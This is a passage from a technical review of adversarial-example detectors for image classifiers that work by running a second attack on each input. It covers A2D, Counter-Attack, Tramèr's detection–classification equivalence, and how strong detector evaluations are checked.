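The detector did much better against attackers who didn't know about it. When they could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, it caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of Carlini-Wagner images with 5% false positives. When the limit was 0.1, these rates fell to 89.6% and 57.0%. Yu and colleagues explain that the Carlini-Wagner loss pushes images much further past the decision boundary. They ran this attack with a fixed limit, so the result doesn't contradict the high detection rates for the version that seeks the smallest successful change.

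On CIFAR-10, the worst-case detection rate against informed attackers was 37.4% at a 20% false positive rate and 18.7% at a 10% false positive rate. Yu and colleagues say this dataset violates both of their assumptions. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as ResNet-101, and clean images with fewer pixels lie comparatively far from the boundary. They advise using the detector only where both assumptions hold.

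### How both rules can be right

The two rules compare clean images with different kinds of adversarial image. A2D's BIM attack needed four iterations on average for clean ImageNet images. That is a lot compared with adversarial images if they have only just crossed the boundary, but very few if they are deep inside a wrong class.

| Position of the image | Steps needed | A2D | Yu and colleagues' detector |
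|---|---|---|---|
| Just past the boundary | Very few | Rejects | Rejects because of the noise test |
| At a typical distance for a clean image | Moderate | Accepts | Accepts |
| Deep inside a wrong class | Many | Accepts | Rejects because of the step test |

Yu and colleagues' detector is therefore already a two-sided test, though it uses noise to find images too close to the boundary. A simpler version would set a lower and an upper limit on the number of steps.

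In the earlier z-score example, a one-sided test with a 10% false positive rate rejects images that need fewer than about 82 iterations. A two-sided test with the same rate, split equally between both ends, rejects images that need fewer than about 71 or more than about 169. It rejects an image that needs 200 iterations, which the one-sided test accepts, but it accepts an image that needs 75, which the one-sided test rejects. Catching deep adversarial images this way means missing some shallow ones or rejecting more clean images.

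The results for Kᵤ suggest that a lower limit on Kᵤ would have helped Yu and colleagues. Their rule rejected 20% of clean images for needing too many steps, but usually caught less than 5% of adversarial ones. By this measure, adversarial images were easier to attack than clean ones, which is the assumption behind A2D. Computing Kᵤ was also faster for PGD images, averaging 0.14 seconds compared with 4.5 seconds for clean ImageNet images. The attacker had used L₄ to make the label easy to change, which a lower limit would detect. Yu and colleagues did not test a lower limit, and an attacker who knew about it could change or drop L₄.

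Zhao and colleagues suggest a different way to add the second side. They pair A2D with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce clean images but tends to do badly on heavily altered ones. A2D rejects images that are too easy to attack, and the autoencoder rejects images an attacker has changed too much.

### What separates images inside the accepted band?

A two-sided test still accepts adversarial images that are as hard to attack as clean ones. In the linear example, an attacker who moves the clean input by 4 leaves it as far from the boundary as before, but on the other side. Any distance limit that rejects the adversarial input therefore also rejects the clean one.

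Attackers can aim for this band fairly directly by adjusting the confidence margin of the first attack. When Zhao and colleagues raised the margin of Carlini-Wagner on MNIST from 0 to 8, the average number of iterations needed for the second attack rose steadily from 1 to 43, and the L2 size of the first change grew from 1.71 to 2.53. An attacker can therefore choose roughly how resistant an image should be, though more resistance requires a larger change.

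A detector needs some other measurement to tell these images apart. One possibility is to compare their reactions to weak and strong noise. As mentioned earlier, Xing and colleagues found that adversarial images move less than clean ones in CLIP's internal representation when the noise is weak. They call this "false stability" and explain it with the approximation

f(x + n) − f(x) ≈ J · n,

where n is the noise and the matrix J describes how strongly each part of the representation f reacts to each pixel. They argue that PGD has already moved the image along the directions in which the representation reacts most, and random noise has almost no component in those directions. This explanation is incomplete, because random noise has almost no component in any particular direction for a clean image either. The representation must also have become less sensitive in the other directions.

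Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, found that stronger noise reverses the difference, moving adversarial images much further than clean ones. The researchers saw this reversal with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and changes to an image's colours or geometry. Yu and colleagues' noise is almost as strong as the Gaussian noise that Malik and colleagues use for detection, which helps explain why one team found adversarial images too unstable and another found them too stable.

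Malik and colleagues suggest that an adversarial image sits in a small, fragile region of CLIP's representation. Weak noise leaves it inside this region, but strong noise pushes it out. If they are right, the size of the region could reveal an adversarial image even when its distance to the nearest boundary looks normal.

Their detector uses only strong noise. On eight collections of specialised images, such as those of pets, flowers and cars, it flagged fewer than 10% of clean images, while the weak-noise rule flagged more than 25%. They then used each rule to decide which images should receive Xing and colleagues' corrective second attack. Switching from weak to strong noise raised accuracy on clean images from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on adversarial images barely changed, from 69.7% to 69.6%. The attackers did not know about the defence, so the results don't show whether someone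 could make an adversarial image that reacts normally to both weak and strong noise.

The difference almost disappeared in two versions of CLIP hardened by training on adversarial examples. Zhou and Patel's measure of gradient consistency could also help inside the accepted band, because it does not depend on the distance to the boundary. However, it too works poorly on hardened classifiers, and it misses attacks with small budgets.

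## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

An attacker who expects a second attack can choose a larger confidence margin, so that the image responds to that attack more like a clean one, as in the linear example. This requires changing the image more, which a person or another detector may notice. The second attack helps against such an attacker only if the changes needed to evade it are large enough to be noticed.

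### The price of a larger margin

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues measured this price on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attacked every image with Carlini-Wagner at five margins and counted how many iterations BIM then needed to change the label again. These are the averages:

| Margin | MNIST, iterations | MNIST, L2 change | CIFAR-10, iterations | CIFAR-10, L2 change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
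| 0 | 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 1.91 | 8.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 2.11 | 17.3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 31.3 | 2.32 | 24.5 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 42.6 | 2.53 | 34.4 | 0.99 |

On MNIST, the attacker gains little. A margin of 8 makes the change to the image 48% larger, and A2D would still reject an image that takes 43 iterations. In A2D's timing tests, the threshold was 122 iterations, and clean MNIST images needed 148 on average.

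The CIFAR-10 figures are less favorable to the defender. In the timing tests, clean images averaged 65 iterations and the threshold was 35, which is almost exactly the number of iterations for images with a margin of 8. That threshold already rejected up to 26% of clean images, and a defender who wanted fewer false alarms would have to lower it. The change to the image more than doubles, but only to 0.99. Spread evenly over the image, that is less than 5 brightness levels out of 255, and many tests on CIFAR-10 allow 8. The comparison with the threshold is rough, because the timing tests probably used other networks.

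The CLEVER scores, which estimate the distance to the boundary, rose more slowly. At a margin of 8 they reached 0.17 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.56 and 0.385 for clean images in the earlier measurement. Between margins of 4 and 6 on MNIST, the score stayed at 0.14 although the iteration count rose by half. The count may therefore overstate how far the attacker has moved the image from the boundary.

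### The designers' own tests

Zhao and colleagues also tested A2D together with defences that work best against large changes. They raised the margin from 0 to 20 and used only the z-score detector with BIM.

On MNIST, the detector combined with A2D was the autoencoder described earlier. The attacker could change each image by an L2 distance of up to 8.4, and without a defence the attack always succeeded. A2D alone caught every adversarial image up to a margin of 15 and missed about 3% at 20. The autoencoder alone missed about 21% at a margin of 0 but none at 20, and the two detectors together caught every adversarial image.

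On CIFAR-10, A2D was paired with a classifier hardened by training on adversarial examples, and the limit was 1.6. Against the hardened classifier alone, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at a margin of 0, 21% at 10, and never at 15 or above, because the attacker could not reach those margins within the limit. With A2D added, the success rate was 0% at a margin of 0 and at most 3% at any other margin. In one example, an attack got past both defences and made the classifier label an aeroplane as a cat, but the altered picture showed the visible outline of a cat.

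The attacker in these tests adapted only weakly to A2D. The attack raised the margin but did nothing else to evade A2D or the autoencoder. The autoencoder comes from an earlier defence called MagNet. Marro and Lombardi point out that Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet by searching for images that fooled both it and the classifier. The tests also leave out ImageNet and A2D alone on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the case that looks worst in the table. The 2024 version repeats these results and adds no other attacks.

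Zhou and colleagues report that attackers who knew about the *Detection by Attack* detector succeeded 2.10% of the time. Here too, the detector's designers ran the test themselves. A better attack could succeed more often, so this rate is a lower limit on what attackers can do.

### Is an attack inside an attack infeasible?

A more direct attacker would include the second attack's iteration count in the quantity they optimise. Zhao and colleagues dismissed this as infeasible, so they did not test it. The count takes only whole-number values, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker who works without gradients would have to rerun the second attack at every step, which multiplies the computing time.

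The computing time slows the attacker down but doesn't prevent the attack. If the attacker takes 1,000 steps and runs 65 iterations of BIM at each one, an image takes about 17 minutes at the 16 milliseconds per iteration that Zhao and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. They computed hundreds of CLEVER scores, each of which takes slightly longer than that. The attacker also has to process only the few images that matter, while the defender has to run a second attack on every image that arrives.

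The missing gradient does not guarantee protection either. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that attackers already use approximations to handle components that have no gradient, such as JPEG compression.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on their own defence, which runs PGD within a small radius of each incoming image and rejects the image if the label changes. They used hardened classifiers. On CIFAR-10, this second attack took ten steps and could change each pixel value by at most 0.0055, or 1.4 brightness levels. They chose that radius so that the defence would reject about 5% of correctly labelled clean images. They then tested the defence against a collection of attacks, several of which took the second attack into account. An attacker can therefore feasibly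 run the defence's attack inside their own, at least when the defence's attack is this short.

The table shows the share of images on which each defence fails, either by mislabelling or rejecting the clean image or by accepting some altered version with a wrong label. Each defence is compared with the same type of hardened classifier that rejects images when its confidence is low. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

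| Images and attacker's L∞ budget | Low confidence rejected | Second attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100% | 9.6% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 53.9% | 44.2% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.5% | 82.9% |

The second attack helps in every row, but on photographs the defence still fails on a large share of images. A theorem in the same paper suggests why. If a perfect second attack has radius r, an altered image gets through only if it lies more than r past the boundary, which effectively reduces the attacker's budget from ε to ε − r. On CIFAR-10, this reduces budgets of 8 and 16 levels only slightly, to 6.6 and 14.6. On MNIST, a radius of 0.1 reduces a budget of 0.4 to 0.3, the size of change for which the classifier had been hardened, and the failure rate drops from 100% to 9.6%.

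### Attackers who want a rejection

An informed attacker may also be satisfied with triggering the detector, because a self-driving car that rejects an image of a road sign can't act on the sign. Most tests count rejecting an altered image as a success for the defence, however small the alteration, so a detector can score well while rejecting images that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

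Chen and colleagues found this problem in CCAT, a defence that trains the classifier to be unsure about altered images. For 99.3% of MNIST images, CCAT rejected at least one version in which no pixel value had changed by more than 0.02. On CIFAR-10, its failure rate was 72.3% when rejecting an altered image never counted as a failure, and 100% when it did count for images altered by up to a tenth of the maximum change allowed to the attacker. The second-attack defence had a failure rate of 43.3% under both rules.

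This good result probably depends on the hardened classifier. With an ordinary classifier, a tiny change can move a clean image close to the decision boundary without crossing it, and the detector would then flag an image whose label is still correct.

### What complexity theory shows

Marro and Lombardi's results on Counter-Attack, their exact defence, are a better argument for the defender than computing time is. Running Counter-Attack is as hard as attacking an undefended ReLU network, since both problems are NP-complete. Fooling it with a budget above its radius ε is harder, because that is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Training a robust classifier, which means finding weights for which no small change to the input alters the label, is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even for a single input.

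The class Σ₂ᴾ includes problems of deciding whether something exists that withstands every possible reply. Most complexity theorists believe that the hardest of these problems would remain hard even for someone who could solve any NP problem instantly. During training, the defender faces the harder problem and the attacker the easier one, which Marro and Lombardi suggest is one reason so many defences fail. Counter-Attack reverses this, so that the attacker faces the harder problem.

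These results are about the worst case. The proofs use networks built to compute logical formulas, and a network trained on photographs may be easier to analyse. Attacking an ordinary classifier is also NP-complete, yet DeepFool usually succeeds in a few steps, so worst-case hardness is weak evidence that the detector is protected.

Marro and Lombardi are aware of this and conjecture that the gap will matter in practice because it does in logic, where "exists, for all" formulas are much harder to solve than ordinary ones. They also expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε. Raising ε prevents this but makes the defence reject more clean images, so they present Counter-Attack as a complement to hardened training, not a replacement.

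The theorem also requires an exact second attack, but A2D and the other working detectors use ordinary attacks, so the argument for infeasibility doesn't apply to them. To evade such a detector, an attacker needs only an image on which its attack fails to find a nearby boundary.

Even the exact defence covers some kinds of change better than others. With an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, its guarantee covers an attacker who instead limits the change to each pixel value only if that limit is at most 0.5/55, or about 2.3 brightness levels.

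### Detection at one distance, classification at half of it

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to labelling them correctly if computing time is unlimited and the classifier only has to withstand changes to the input half as large as those the detector handles. Many researchers have assumed that detection is easier.

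Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε for some clean image. It accepts the clean image with the correct label, and it rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never has to reject:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If the detector accepts the image, use its label.
2. Otherwise, search everything within ε/2 of the image for an input that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

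If an attacker has moved the clean image by at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because the clean image is within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. The search may find another accepted input first, but that input is also within ε/2 of the altered image. It is therefore within ε of the clean image, where the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the answer is correct either way. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

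The search in step 2 is far too slow for a real network, so the classifier is impractical. But it uses the detector exactly as trained and needs no extra data.

The proof in the other direction uses a second attack. Tramèr starts with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and turns it into a detector by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. If the detector accepts a wrongly labelled image within ε of the clean one, then everything within ε/2 of that image has the same wrong label. This includes the midpoint between the two images, which is also within ε/2 of the clean image, so the classifier could not have been robust at ε/2.

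An exact second attack with radius ε/2 is therefore as robust at ε as its classifier is at ε/2, and no better. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr considered, trained without extra data, correctly labeled about 79% of images under attacks of up to 4 brightness levels. Adding an exact second attack would let it handle the same share at 8 levels. That would be an improvement, since Chen and colleagues put the best hardened classifiers at no more than about 67% at that distance in 2023. But a classifier that attackers can always fool at 4 levels would gain nothing, because the check would reject every clean image that the classifier labels correctly.

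### What strong detection claims imply

The theorem also gives a way to check whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr took 14 published detectors and calculated the robust accuracy that each one implied at its stated distance:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − classifier's error on clean images.

He then looked up the best known classifier at half that distance. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a slow classifier better than any known one, often by a wide margin. For instance, the claim for a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues implied at least 75% at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Yu and colleagues, who had tested their detector against informed attackers, are also among the 12, but their claim implied only 7%, compared with 5% for the best known classifier.

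Tramèr did not include A2D, but the same comparison can be made for its two combined tests. On MNIST, A2D and the autoencoder together stopped every attempt by an attack with an L2 size of up to 8.4. If they could stop every possible attack of that size, this would imply a classifier that resists changes of 4.2 on nearly every image, unless the defence also rejected most clean images. The classifier in Tramèr's comparison had an accuracy of 0% at about 4.5. He also notes that a budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit. With a budget of 8.4, an attacker could often turn one ordinary digit into another, and no detector could tell that the result was adversarial. The 0% success rate therefore shows that this particular attack failed, not that every attack within the budget would fail.

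The CIFAR-10 result is less extreme. The limit there was 1.6, and the best classifier in Tramèr's table reached 66% at 0.85, slightly more than half that limit. A2D with the hardened classifier let through at most 3% of attacks. If this held against all attackers, it would beat the best classifiers of 2021 unless false alarms and ordinary mistakes on clean images together affected about 31% of images.

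A detection claim could still be true if the detector's designers made a breakthrough without noticing, or if unlimited computing time allows robustness that nobody has yet achieved. Tramèr doubts the second possibility. Hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers can already label all their training images correctly under attack and fail only on new ones, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power.

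Certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees, closely fit the predicted factor of two. The best certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4 levels, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8 levels. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% for classifiers and 32% for detectors.

The theorem does not affect the results for attackers who don't know about the detector. A2D can catch nearly all DeepFool images without being robust in Tramèr's sense, because a DeepFool attacker does not look for the worst image within the budget.

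### How to tell whether a test was strong enough

Many detectors that had looked reliable failed independent re-tests, usually because the original test used a weak attack. A weak attack is hard to recognise from the paper alone, since the result looks the same when the defence is strong. Cinà and colleagues add that many tests compare attacks on mismatched models, with unverified code and unequal computing time.

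*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to check whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence, without having to break the defence first. The network's internal layers are kept, but its last layer is replaced to make a two-class classifier that is certain to have an adversarial example within the attacker's perturbation limit. The original attack is then run on this classifier. If it fails to find an adversarial example there, its failure against the original defence is little evidence that the defence is robust.

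When a defense uses a detector, the check needs two versions. In one, the planted example is an image that the detector accepts. In the other, the researchers reverse the detector's verdict, so the attack has to find an image that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to 13 published defences that they or others had broken with stronger attacks. For 11 of them, the original test fell short of the required 95% success rate. Three of the 13 were detectors, though none used a second attack. One of these had a reported robust accuracy of 99% against an attack aimed only at the classifier. That attack found the planted examples in 26% of cases in the first version of the check and 63% in the second. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector found them in 99%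 of cases and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to below 12%.

An evaluation can pass and still be flawed. Two of the flawed evaluations passed, one because the researchers had run a sound attack with the wrong labels, and the other because the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing usually succeeded.

The check would suit A2D's own evaluation. Zhao and colleagues' attack raises the margin without using the iteration count, so it is unclear whether it would find images that A2D accepts when such images are known to exist.

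An average success rate can also hide the worst cases. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues that an audit should search for the images that are easiest to attack, and should treat a failure as more serious when a smaller change causes it. For a second-attack detector, the easiest images might be clean ones close to a boundary, since a small total change could carry them well past it.

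*Learning to Verify* (2026) lists three requirements for a credible evaluation: an attack on the detector itself, proof that the attack stayed within its limits, and a report of how often it succeeded. No independent test of this kind seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026 for A2D, *Detection by Attack* or Rottmann and colleagues' detector. Rottmann and colleagues do have a convergence theorem, but it assumes a margin of zero. The closest independent evidence concerns related methods, and it is unfavourable. An informed attack defeated Yu and colleagues' detector, and Hedge Defense slightly lowered the accuracy of the classifier it was meant to protect. Zhou and Patel found that the attack on Yu and colleagues' detector only slightly weakened their own, but the attack was not designed for detectors like theirs, which measure how consistent the gradients are.
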